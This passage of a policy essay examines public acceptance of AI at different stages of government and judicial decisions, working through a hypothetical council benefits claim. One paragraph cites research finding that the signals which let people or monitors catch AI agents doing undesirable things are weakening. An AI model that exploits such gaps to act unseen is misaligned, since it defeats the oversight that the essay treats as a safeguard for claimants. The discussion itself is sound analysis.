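| Determining eligibility for benefits | Fact-finding or final decision | 3.59 | 49% | 20% | 60% |
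| Diagnosing mental health conditions | Fact-finding | 3.10 | 82% | 39% | 48% |
| Judging small claims and civil disputes | Final decision | 2.64 | 68% | 50% | 67% |
| Conducting first police interviews | Fact-finding | 2.46 | 77% | 52% | 67% |
| Deciding asylum and immigration cases | Final decision | 2.42 | 77% | 46% | 72% |
| Surgery with no doctor present | Implementation | 1.90 | 96% | 63% | 49% |
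| Criminal sentencing without human review | Final decision | 1.85 | 91% | 50% | 62% |

People's acceptance of AI doesn't follow the order of the stages in a decision. They found AI police interviews less acceptable than AI judges in small claims, although an interview only gathers facts. The wish to be heard could explain this, because a police interview is where a suspect first gives her side. Fraud detection scored almost two points higher than emergency triage, although both sort cases. But the wording affects the comparison, since the item on sentencing included "without human review" and the one on benefits didn't.

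The five qualities together predicted 91% of the variation in average acceptability between uses. Risk and benefit alone predicted 70%, so the other three seem to capture something beyond risk and benefit. Reduced accountability mattered for organisations' uses of AI, but not significantly for personal ones.

In Eriksson and colleagues' study, AI asylum decisions scored 3.2 points lower than fraud detection. In their model, dishonesty accounts for an estimated 0.9 points of the difference, unnaturalness for 0.8, risk for 0.7, reduced accountability for 0.5 and lower benefit for 0.4. Accountability therefore seems to be a fairly small concern among several.

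The 91% figure probably overstates the influence of these reasons. People ticked the qualities just before they rated acceptability, so someone who disliked a use may have ticked every bad quality on the list. When Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to the perceptions of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, the figure fell to 47%. Calling a use unnatural may also be little more than a way of disapproving of it.

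### Which stages would each reason protect?

The reasons make different predictions about where people will want a human:

| What people want | Where they should most want a human | Where they should mind AI least |
|---|---|---|
| To be heard | Wherever they give their side, usually in fact-finding | Calculating and paying an award |
| To be seen as individuals | Risk scoring and interpreting the facts | Collecting standard documents |
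| To understand the decision | Any stage that nobody explains | Any stage with clear reasons |
| A moral judgment by a human | Decisions about blame or need, including some triage | Applying fixed rules |
| Someone accountable | The final decision, and actions that are hard to reverse | Earlier stages, if an official answers for them |

Wanting to be heard, to be seen as an individual or to hold someone to account gives people little reason to object to software that collects bank statements, so any of the three could explain why acceptance fell after the first stage in the Lithuanian court survey. If people mainly wanted someone to be accountable, acceptance should have fallen again between interpreting the evidence and choosing the verdict, but it hardly changed. Wanting to be seen as an individual fits the answers better, because a machine can misjudge someone's circumstances as soon as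 it interprets the evidence. This is only weak evidence, since the survey defined automation differently at each stage.

An experiment could separate the reasons by splitting up jobs that usually go together. In one version of Maureen's claim, an officer would listen to her account of the nephew and record it, and software would then decide. In another, she would type her account into a form, software would work out whether he lives there, and a named officer would sign the decision and answer for it. People who mainly want a human to hear them should prefer the first, and people who mainly want accountability the second.

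The same experiment could test the other reasons. Half the participants could imagine the claim was their own and half that it was a stranger's, which should matter if they worry about uniqueness neglect. Some could get an explanation of the decision. The researchers could also vary whether the decision depended on a fixed rule or on how much Maureen deserved help, since only the second calls for a moral judgment. With enough participants, they could compare the sizes of the effects to see which reasons matter most at each stage.

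The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of research in the UK, found no study of how AI had affected the people whose legal cases it had helped to sort, advise on or decide. Evaluations had instead asked the staff who used the tools. Interviews with those people could show whether they felt heard or knew whom to hold responsible.

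## Do survey answers predict what people do, and do they change with experience?

Nearly everyone in the studies so far was judging a hypothetical case or someone else's. A benefits claimant might say in a survey that software shouldn't decide claims, then choose it over an officer because it answers the same day. Or she might approve of the software in the survey, then demand an officer as soon as it rejects her claim.

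Researchers seldom check whether survey answers predict what people do. *Understanding Users' Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, a literature review, lists 14 publications that measured real behaviour, such as using or buying an AI service. Many more measured intentions or opinions, including 23 on whether people intended to use AI and 18 on whether they intended to accept it.

### What could distort the answers

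Convenience samples, such as the volunteers in the Lithuanian court survey or the online workers Hermstrüwer and Langenbach recruited, can't show how many people in a country approve of AI. They bias comparisons between stages less, since people who like technology would tend to favour AI at every stage.

Vague descriptions are more damaging, because people may fill the gaps differently at each stage, as patients in Aachen probably did for diagnosis and triage. An "algorithm" could also be anything from a points table to a chatbot, and the label itself affects how people react. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis that pooled experiments with 76,142 people, found that consumers reacted worst to robots and other AI with a body, and less badly to AI assistants or mere algorithms.

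The human decision-maker in the scenarios is often better than the one people would really get. The divorce experiment offered an experienced local judge, and the judge in Fine and colleagues' study relied on expertise, but a real claimant may get a tired officer with a backlog. Flattering descriptions inflate the preference for a human, perhaps most at the final decision, because people can more easily imagine wisdom in a judge than in a filing clerk.

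Much of the evidence also predates everyday chatbots. The EU budget experiment dates from 2019, the Cologne survey from 2020 and the Lithuanian one from 2021, while the Aachen patients answered in the first year after ChatGPT's release. The age of the evidence can't fully explain the results, because the first of the German eye-consultation experiments, in 2025, and Chen and colleagues' 2026 paper still found resistance when AI took a larger role. But the Germans who rated AI mediation as highly as AI legal advice also answered in 2025.

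### Letting a machine punish you

Some economists avoid imaginary cases by running games in which decisions cost people money. *Judged by Robots* (Locci and Massoni, 2025) used a game of 20 rounds. In each round, four players started with 200 points and decided how many to put into a common project. Every point contributed returned half a point to each of the four players, so the group gained when everybody contributed, but each player did better by keeping their own points.

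Anyone who contributed less than 200 points had to pay a penalty, and could choose whether a computer or a fifth player, the observer, would impose it. In one version, both followed the same table of penalties. A player who kept 100 points gained 50 by doing so and then lost 95 points, worth about €3.50 if the researchers drew that round for payment. In another version, the penalty for the same offence was either 95 or 150 points. The computer picked one at random, while the observer decided which to impose. In the last version, players didn't know how many points either would deduct.

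Players who had seriously broken the rule preferred to be punished by the computer rather than an observer when they were unsure how severe the penalty would be. They may have expected an observer, unlike a computer, to be angry with them. Observers were generally reluctant to hand the punishment over to the computer, but did so more often when they had no say over the size of the penalty.

Locci and Massoni also asked players how fair the punishment was. Ratings for the human and the computer were similar, except when a human observer could have chosen the harsher penalty but chose the milder one. Players thought this fairer than the same penalty from the computer. People seem to give more credit for leniency when a person has chosen it. The Americans who expected officials to "apply equity" in welfare claims may have been hoping for this kind of leniency.

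Most vignette studies found a larger and more general advantage for humans. Real money may explain part of the difference, but the question probably matters too. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked whether a procedure was fair, while the players judged the punishment. Grolleau, Mungan and Mzoughi (2024) also asked about the punishment in their vignette study, *Perceptions of Justice*, and got a similar result with no money at stake. They gave 209 people a story in which a judge or an AI program punished someone for leaving dog waste on the street or for starting a fire that destroyed ten hectares of forest. For dog waste, the judge and the AI both scored 5.6 out of 7 for fairness. For the fire, the judge scored 4.8 and the AI 4.5, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups of 50 to 65 people.

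People may therefore accept a machine's penalty as fair and still object to having a machine set it.

### Choosing who divides the money

Surveys suggest that people least want to give machines decisions that have no correct answer. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) tested one such decision, how to divide earnings between two people. Participants earned tokens by winning a coin toss, counting zeros in a grid against the clock and solving a puzzle from an intelligence test. A hundred tokens were worth between €1 and €6. The researchers then paired participants, and a third party could redistribute each pair's earnings. The third party could reasonably split everything equally, or let people keep what they had earned by effort but share what they had won by luck.

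Before learning the result, each participant chose between an anonymous person with nothing to gain and an algorithm trained on people's choices in an earlier study. If a pair disagreed, one partner's choice was picked at random. More than 60% chose the algorithm. Chugunova and Luhan had expected people to prefer a human unless they feared bias, so in some versions they let the human see which painting each participant had preferred, which could lead to favouritism. This made no real difference to whether participants chose the human or the algorithm.

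Yet participants were slightly more satisfied with decisions made by a human, whatever the decision was. A researcher who measured only satisfaction would have concluded that people prefer human decision-makers, the opposite of what their choices showed. Maureen could likewise choose the council's software and then feel worse about its decision than she would have felt about an officer's.

Participants cared less about who made the decision than about what was decided. They tolerated a division that differed from their own ideal if they could see a principle behind it, but reacted badly to one that fitted no principle. This resembles Martin and Waldman's finding that arbitrary factors reduced an algorithm's legitimacy.

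In both games, the alternative to the algorithm was a stranger with no training, which may explain why people chose the algorithm so often. Paying people doesn't by itself make them choose a machine, since the students in Filiz and colleagues' experiment also had money at stake and still turned to the human expert more often for serious jobs. The games are good evidence that the preference for a human depends on which human is available. But because the sums were small and neither game offered a hearing, an appeal or an official who could override the computer, they are weak evidence about what people would choose when their rent is at stake.

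The meta-analysis suggests that imaginary cases tend to exaggerate resistance, because consumers' aversion to AI was smaller in studies closer to real life. Across 440 results, that aversion averaged about a fifth of a standard deviation, close to the gap between a human alone and a machine alone in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment. However, these were studies of consumers, who can usually take their business elsewhere, unlike benefit claimants.

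### What Pakistani judges did with an AI assistant

The largest experiment in a working court system studied judges. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with Pakistan's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and laws. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges, about half of those in the country, to one of three groups. The experiment used two courses. The tailored course consisted of six evening lectures with practical assignments on using JudgeGPT and checking its answers, and the generic course covered technology and law more broadly.

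| Group | Judges | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and tailored training | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT and generic training | 180 | 10 | 25 |
| Generic training only | 182 | comparison group | comparison group |

Judges with generic training had the same tool but rarely used it. A little instruction changed this behaviour a great deal, so low use does not necessarily mean that people reject a tool.

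Attitudes changed less, partly because they were already near the top of the scale. Judges without JudgeGPT rated their support for using generative AI in their work at 3.5 on a four-point scale, and access to the tool raised this by about 0.2 points. Support also seems to have risen among judges with generic training, who seldom used the tool, so hands-on experience may not be the cause. Some judges may have reported more support to please the academy, which ran both the course and the survey.

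AI use was spreading even among judges without JudgeGPT. Before the experiment, about a quarter of all the judges said they were familiar with tools like ChatGPT. In the follow-up survey, 55% of those without JudgeGPT called themselves frequent users of generative AI. The questions differed, but a survey of judges' habits can go out of date within a year or two.

Courts with more trained judges also resolved more cases. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that a district where about 20% of judges had received JudgeGPT and tailored training resolved 1,848 more cases a year than it would have with none, an increase equal to 6.3% of the average. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%, which may be due to chance. The court records gave only district totals and covered one year after the first training course. The rate at which higher courts overturn the decisions would be a better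 test of quality than the number of appeals, but it is too early to know that rate.

In nearly 60% of the prompts in the chat logs, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a law. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided the point and wanted help writing or editing the text. In another fifth, the judge asked the AI to do something closer to judging, such as assessing what the right decision was, supplying the reasoning or writing an order without much guidance. Tailored training shifted judges' use of the AI towards improving and summarising text.

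That last fifth contrasts sharply with the survey of American federal judges, in which two out of 110 said they used AI to make decisions. The countries and tools differ, and a judge who asks a chatbot for the right decision may ignore the answer. But people answering a questionnaire may not think of such a request as letting AI decide, while logs can record it however the judge would describe it.

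The experiment measured the behaviour of judges, who had all agreed to take part, not public consent. Its data came from surveys of judges, court statistics, written opinions and the tool's own records, none of which recorded the views of litigants or the public. Appeals are the closest evidence of those views, but people appeal because they lost and think they can win, and they can't object to a judge's use of AI if they don't know about it. The Dublin experiment on explanations also showed that people can become less willing to appeal without getting a better ruling.

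### Using a service without choosing its AI

Uptake can be misleading in medicine for a similar reason. Suppose a hospital adds software to its breast screening programme and attendance stays the same. Patients may be content with the software, but they may also be unaware of it, or may dislike it less than they fear cancer.

*53% of US adults feel they have no say* (Gleeson, 2026) reports that just over half of adults in a Pew Research Center survey felt they had little or no control over the use of AI in their healthcare. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Kikuchi, 2026) found that 72% thought it extremely or very important for a provider to tell them when AI is used in their care. If a clinic doesn't tell patients that it uses AI, we can't infer from its attendance figures that they accept it.

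Refusals would be more informative where patients know about the AI and have a real alternative. A clinic could offer screening with or without AI support, keep the waiting time the same for both, and count how many people choose each. It could then lengthen the wait for the human-only service and see how many still want it. Unlike a rating from 1 to 7, this would measure how much patients value the human-only service by how much longer they will wait for it.

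The people in Britain who asked a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting the NHS chose to use AI themselves, but many might still object if a hospital used it to decide which patients to see first. Convenience probably explains some of this chatbot use, since chatbots are available at night, when GP surgeries are closed.

### Have attitudes warmed?

General attitudes toward AI in the United States have not become more positive. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five differently worded surveys, and in every one more people viewed AI negatively than positively. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, found that concern was growing among young adults, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits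 from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) suggests that it is also growing in the country as a whole.

Trends in other countries differ. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) shows that attitudes to AI improved markedly in Indonesia between 2024 and 2025, while trust and excitement fell notably in some other countries. In Britain, the Health Foundation's surveys found no change in support for AI in patient care over the same period.

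Pew has asked one relevant question both before and after chatbots became common, and the answers hardly changed between 2022 and 2026. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, in which 37% thought using AI for things like diagnosis and treatment would lead to better health for patients, 36% expected worse health and 26% expected little difference.

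The average stayed stable, but some groups' views moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share expecting worse health rose from 29% to 45%. Among those aged 65 and over, the share expecting better health rose by eight points to 42%. Pessimism also grew by 11 points among Hispanic adults and 12 points among Black adults. If using chatbots generally made people view medical AI more favourably, young adults' views should have improved most, since they tend to use chatbots more. They may instead have seen more of the chatbots' mistakes, or their worries about AI and jobs may have affected their view of medical AI.

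In experiments, by contrast, *Not all AI is created equal* found that aversion to AI had shrunk over two decades and was close to zero in the most recent years, especially in judgments of how competent or effective AI is. Some of this trend may come from changes in which products and people researchers studied. The two findings can both be true, because a person can come to think that AI does a job as well as a human and also worry more about what it will do to society.

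If so, acceptance should grow unevenly across the stages of a decision. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) is a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, according to a summary by MIT Sloan. It found that people preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and the task didn't call for personal treatment, as with sales forecasting. Greater confidence in AI's abilities might therefore make Maureen happier for software to calculate her award, but do less to change her mind about who should assess her household.

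The repeated surveys can't test this prediction because Pew's 2022 comparison combines diagnosis and treatment in one question about results, not acceptance. Only a survey that repeatedly asked similar people the same questions about each stage could show whether the differences in acceptance between stages are growing.

In the 2026 answers, acceptance still differed widely between tasks. Yam and colleagues asked about eight healthcare tasks, and 78% of Americans were open to AI translating for patients, including 26% who would let it work alone. About half or more were open to AI analysing and explaining scans and lab results if a human reviewed its work. The task most like Maureen's claim was deciding on health insurance claims. Only 5% would let AI do that alone, and 46% wanted it to have no part.

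## What does this imply for handing over decisions stage by stage?

A council that wanted to use more AI could hand over claims like Maureen's one stage at a time. Software would gather the facts first, recommend awards once it had proved reliable, and make final decisions last, if ever. Staged delegation looks sensible because people object most to AI that decides alone, and because an officer still has time to correct a mistake made early in a claim.

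*Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* sets out a similar roadmap for forensic science, in which algorithms take on a larger role level by level when experts compare evidence such as fingerprints. At level 4, the algorithm provides the basis for the reported conclusion. The expert no longer forms an opinion but checks that the algorithm suits the evidence and that the laboratory applies it properly. The roadmap reserves this level for algorithms capable of such independence and for experts experienced in using them. According to the roadmap, if a court rejects an algorithm at this level, the evidence as a whole may fail with it, because the conclusion has no other basis.

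### Is fact-finding the right place to start?

The court evidence supports handing over only part of fact-finding at first. The Lithuanians in Barysė and Sarel's survey wanted the most automation in gathering information, but much less once the software had to interpret it. A council that followed their answers would let software fetch Maureen's bank statements and leave an officer to decide whether her nephew lives with her. Respondents wanted about equally little automation in all the later stages, so the survey doesn't show which to hand over next.

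Even collecting documents can decide a claim. Suppose Maureen's nephew rents a room across town, and she uploads his tenancy agreement along with 40 other pages. If the software leaves the agreement out of the file, the officer will probably conclude that he lives with Maureen and reduce her award. It will look as if the officer alone made the decision, and made it carefully. An officer who doubts a calculation can redo it, but she is unlikely to notice that a page is missing.

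Definitions of automation can overlook this kind of influence. *Conceptualizing Automated Decision-Making in Organizational Contexts* defines a decision as automated only when an algorithm determines the final choice, rather than just supporting it. Software that collects documents would normally fall outside this definition, even though here it leaves the officer with only one reasonable answer. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* raises a similar concern about algorithms that supply information to officials, and stresses that researchers know little about how these algorithms affect officials' decisions.

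People may therefore accept AI most readily at the stage where its influence is hardest to see. They might change their minds if they knew about it, which an experiment could test by telling half the respondents that the software sometimes leaves out pages. But this doesn't rule out handing over that stage first, since an officer with ten minutes to read 40 pages will also overlook things. A simple safeguard would be to send Maureen a list of the documents in her file before anybody decides, because she is the person most likely to notice that the tenancy agreement is missing.

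Triage is a bigger problem for the proposal. It comes before fact-finding, so a council that handed over stages in their usual order would start with one that only 28% of the Aachen patients favoured. Opinions of triage vary, though, and Americans were fairly comfortable with AI that flags fraudulent transactions. Mistakes in triage are also hard to find, because a council that checks only claims with high risk scores will never learn how many of the others were wrong.

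### Could early success lead to failure?

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, argue that handing public work to AI could fail because it succeeds at first, which they call "failure by success". They use principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when someone (the principal) gives a job to someone else (the agent) and can't fully supervise the work. Officials may not understand how an AI system reaches its results, and they may be unable to take the work back after losing the staff who used to do it. Citizens may have no practical way to challenge mistakes. Early savings encourage governments to use more AI, which makes these problems worse, and eventually the public notices.

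They tested part of the argument in a preregistered experiment with 1,198 people in Britain. Everyone read three stories, about tax returns, welfare applications and bail. In one version of each story, officials did the work, with delays or inconsistent decisions. In another, AI made the service faster and more consistent. The other three versions began with this favourable account of AI and added a problem. The table shows average answers on scales from 1 to 7.

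| Version of the story | Trust in government | Feeling of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI brings benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI brings benefits, but nobody can understand its decisions | 2.66 | 5.43 |
| AI brings benefits, but the government can't easily go back | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI brings benefits, but people can't easily challenge it | 2.76 | 5.36 |

The favourable account raised trust by half a point, or about a third of a standard deviation, but made people feel less in control. Each added problem lowered trust by more than the favourable account had raised it. The feeling of lost control was 1.2 to 1.3 points higher than with the version about officials, a large effect for a short text.

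The stories also changed how much people wanted the government to use AI. After reading about officials, 45% wanted it to use more AI. After the favourable AI story, only 23% did, perhaps because the story already described as much AI use as they wanted. When the story included a problem, between 66% and 71% wanted less.

The results are less clear for welfare, the story closest to Maureen's claim. Trust was significantly lower than in the version about officials only when nobody could understand the AI's decisions (by 0.40 points). The drops for a system that was hard to reverse (0.24) or hard to challenge (0.20) could be due to chance. This may be because the officials in the story were slow, taking four to six weeks to process a standard application. Compared with the favourable AI story, though, each problem lowered trust by about 0.9 points or more.

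Americans in the experiment with four procedures tolerated light human review, but people may do so only as long as they assume it works. One version of the welfare story describes a system that is hard to challenge, in which a supervisor officially approves every decision but has no time to review most of them properly. People trusted the government much less after reading this version than after reading the favourable one. But it also described a long and complicated appeals process, so we can't tell how much people minded the inadequate review itself.

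The experiment supports only the first and last steps of the "failure by success" argument, that benefits raise trust and that learning about problems lowers it. Wuttke and colleagues compared people who read different stories at about the same time, so they didn't observe a government using more AI or a public changing its mind. The stories also presented the problems as established facts. In one, the agency had laid off staff and could no longer find the cause of its errors, which would be a good reason to trust it less even without AI. A government can avoid that outcome by keeping enough staff and a working appeals process.

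Some evidence suggests that people suspect this danger even without being warned. In a pre-test with 301 other participants, even the favourable AI story made people more likely to agree that the government could no longer function without AI. Agreement rose by 0.81 points, about half as much as after the story that explicitly described this dependency.

Each time a council hands a stage of a decision to AI and it goes well, the council has a reason to hand over the next one. But it may also lose the officers who could take the work back. A council should therefore check that it can still reverse one stage before it hands over another.

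### Who does the work and who has authority

People who use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, often want the agent to do much of the work. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026 about 45 uses, from booking travel to coping with emotional distress, with each person judging nine. People wanted AI to do "a lot" of the task or all of it in 41% of answers, and all of it in only 15%. On average, they trusted a human-AI team as much as a human worker, and trusted an AI agent alone less.

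Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people prefer "bounded autonomy", where AI does much of the work and a human keeps authority over important decisions. One participant wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to ask before confirming any of them. The conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data, because when people described how they wanted AI to do a task, only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly kept a human's right to review, approve or override. Others may have taken that right for granted, since they weren't asked about it. People who wanted no AI for a task weren't asked how AI should do it.

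The survey's findings also apply only loosely to government. Somebody who asks an agent to book a flight has chosen the agent and given it instructions, and can stop using it. Maureen has no such control over the council's software. The participants were also unusually comfortable with AI, and 88% called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it.

Still, it is useful for a council to distinguish doing the work from having authority over it. Software could do nearly all the work on a claim while an officer kept the power to stop it. An officer could also do all the difficult work and leave the binding calculation to software, as the Finnish authorities do. A plan for handing over stages should therefore specify who does the work at each stage and who can stop or change the result.

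Staged delegation might also make people more comfortable with AI as they get used to it. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people who had used AI for a task wanted slightly more automation of it (0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 4), after accounting for other differences. But people who like the idea of using AI for a task are more likely to have tried it, so this is weak evidence that using AI makes people want more automation.

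### Better AI makes review harder

The accuracy argument for handing decisions to AI gets stronger as AI improves. The length of the tasks that leading models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), an article about *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report by the evaluation organisation METR. Models still did worse than people on some tasks that call for judgment, such as scoring philosophical arguments. If they also do worse on the parts of benefits decisions that call for judgment, software will be ready to calculate Maureen's award before it is ready to assess her household.

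But better AI can make human reviewers less careful. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* describes a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 CVs, some with recommendations from an AI of randomly assigned quality. According to the abstract published by Innovation Growth Lab, recruiters with the better AI judged applications less accurately than those with the worse one, who put in more effort and spent more time on each CV. Hiring software engineers is different from awarding benefits, but a benefits officer has the same reason to stop checking software that is nearly always right.

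Review can become harmful as the software improves, even if the officer stays just as careful. Suppose she corrects 80% of the software's mistakes and wrongly changes 0.5% of the claims it got right. If the software gets 50 out of 1,000 claims wrong, she corrects 40 and adds about five mistakes, which reduces the total from 50 to about 15. If a better version gets only five wrong, she corrects four and again adds about five, which raises the total from five to about six.

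In general, review reduces the number of mistakes only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *w*, where *e* is the software's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the officer corrects, and *w* is the share of correct results that she wrongly changes. This condition becomes harder to meet as *e* falls. Lack of practice will probably also lower *c*, since the officer now sees one mistake in every 200 claims and used to see one in every 20. But the formula counts all mistakes equally. Her review would still be worthwhile if the software's rare mistakes made people lose their homes and hers cost them a few pounds.

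Advanced AI may also become harder to supervise for technical reasons. The UK AI Security Institute tests how easily people and other software can catch AI agents doing something undesirable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make catching them possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. This matters little for a program that calculates awards by fixed rules, because anyone can retrace the sum, but much more for an agent that reads Maureen's documents, contacts her landlord and summarises what it found. The council could use a second AI to check the first, but the institute's warning also applies to monitoring by AI.

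### A schedule for Maureen's council

A council could deal with these problems by attaching conditions to each handover. The table shows a possible schedule for a council that processes 2,000 claims a year. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Job | Software takes it over if | Officers take it back if |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting documents | It misses a relevant document in at most 2% of claims | It misses one in more than 4% |
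| Recommending awards in undisputed claims | At most 2% are wrong, and officers catch at least 80% of errors planted as a test | More than 4% are wrong, or officers catch fewer than 60% of planted errors |
| Deciding undisputed claims | At most 1% are wrong, appeals overturn at most 10 in 1,000, and the council passes a reversal test | Either rate doubles, or the council fails the test |
| Choosing claims for extra checks | Checks find at least twice as many errors as in randomly chosen claims, and delay nobody by more than a week | Either condition fails |
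| Deciding who lives in a household, or stopping a payment | Officers keep this job | Not applicable |

This order differs from the order of stages in a claim. Triage comes late in the schedule because the council needs random checks to find out whether the scores work. Routine payments could be handed over early, but an officer still decides whether to stop a payment, because a later refund wouldn't get Maureen's flat back if she had already lost it.

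The council runs a trial with 600 claims before it lets software recommend awards. Officers and the software assess the claims separately, and a panel of experienced staff then decides the right answer for each.

| Type of claim | Number | Officers' mistakes | Software's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisputed | 540 | 18 (3.3%) | 3 (0.6%) |
| Disputed household | 60 | 6 (10%) | 9 (15%) |
| All | 600 | 24 (4%) | 12 (2%) |

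The council should begin by handing over claims where there is no dispute about who lives in the household. The software makes half as many mistakes as officers overall, but it does worse than they do on disputed claims. The difference of three mistakes could easily be chance, but it gives the council no reason to hand those claims over.

Somebody still has to decide which claims are undisputed. If software does this triage, it could send Maureen's claim down the automatic route even though her nephew's stays raise a question. The council's audits need to cover this sorting too, and both Maureen and the officers should be able to move her claim to the disputed group.

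Suppose officers then change only 1% of the recommendations. To check whether this reflects good software or careless review, the council plants 50 claims with known errors. Officers catch 15, or 30%, far below the required 80%. The council could ask officers to form their own view before they see the recommendation. If the software is accurate enough to meet the conditions for deciding alone, the council could instead let it do so and move the officers to disputes and appeals. That would be more honest than paying for review that doesn't work, but the decisions would then legally count as automated.

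Appeal rates can mislead as well. When officers decided undisputed claims, 30 in 1,000 people appealed and 10 won. After the software takes over, 15 appeal and 10 win. The share of appeals that succeed has doubled from a third to two thirds, so the drop in appeals may not mean that people are more satisfied. People with weak cases may have stopped appealing because the software explains its decisions better, but people with good cases may have given up too. The council can check whether they have by re-examining a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed against.

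The better the software gets, the more decisions the council has to check to know how good it is. If the council audits 300 decisions and finds no mistakes, it can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, it would need to find no mistakes in about 3,000 decisions, more than it makes in a year. Small councils that use the same software would have to pool their results to check that many.

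The reversal test has two parts. In the first, officers process all new claims without the software for two weeks a year. The council passes this part if they take no more than one and a half times as long as they did before the handover and get no more than 4% of awards wrong. In the second, the council responds to an imaginary fault, such as the software having counted some pensions twice since March. Staff must identify everybody affected and work out what the council owes them within ten working days.

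Officers will lose their skills if they practise for only two weeks a year, so the council might leave a random tenth of undisputed claims to them permanently. This would also show how the software compares with officers over time. But at the error rates in the trial, those 180 or so claimants would face about five more mistakes a year than if software had handled their claims. The council would be asking them to bear a small risk so that officers could take over everyone else's claims if the software failed.

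### Should public acceptance set the pace?

None of the conditions in the schedule depends on public approval. Public opinion isn't evidence of how often the software is wrong or whether officers catch its mistakes. Nor does majority approval make it right to treat a minority unfairly. Most of the public will never claim housing benefit, so a survey of all residents would mainly record the views of people with nothing at stake.

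Public opinion can help settle what the conditions should be. Accuracy tests can't establish whether refusing an eligible person is worse than paying an ineligible one, or how much longer people should wait for a decision so that an officer can hear them. These are questions about values, and claimants and taxpayers have a right to a say in them. Also, if distrust of the software stops eligible people from applying, a system that makes fewer mistakes could still leave more of them without help.

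There is also a good case for handing over decisions only as fast as people accept it. Maureen can't take her claim to another council if she dislikes the software. Nobody knows the real error rates at first, so public reluctance gives the council time to measure them. Moving too quickly could also damage other services. In the experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, each story concerned a single service, but the stories that included a problem made most people want less AI in government generally.

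The main argument against waiting is that it also harms people. At the error rates in the trial, officers would get about 28 more awards wrong than the software in every 1,000 undisputed claims. The people affected would probably never know that the software would have got their claims right, so they would have no reason to complain. The American child protection score cut injuries by 29%. An agency that delayed a similar tool until parents approved of it would have to justify the injuries the tool might have prevented in the meantime.

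Acceptance can also encourage an agency to hand over stages too fast. People approve of collecting documents by computer, although a missing page can decide a claim, and they may be satisfied with reviewers who catch no mistakes. If approval were enough to trigger the next handover, agencies would have a reason to raise approval, for example with friendly explanations or hearings that never change the result, because that would be easier than reducing mistakes.

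If people object, the council should therefore pause long enough to find out why, because they may have noticed a fault that its tests missed. The software should still have to pass those tests even if people approve of it.

The hardest case is software that passes every test but that many people still object to. If claimants object because they expect mistakes, the council can publish the software's results. If they simply want a person to handle their claim, the council could offer them an officer and a longer wait, without delaying everyone else. This wouldn't work for triage, where each person's place in the queue depends on how the council ranks the others. The council has to use one system for everyone, and elected councillors are in a better position to choose it than the software's supplier because they answer to the public for the choice.
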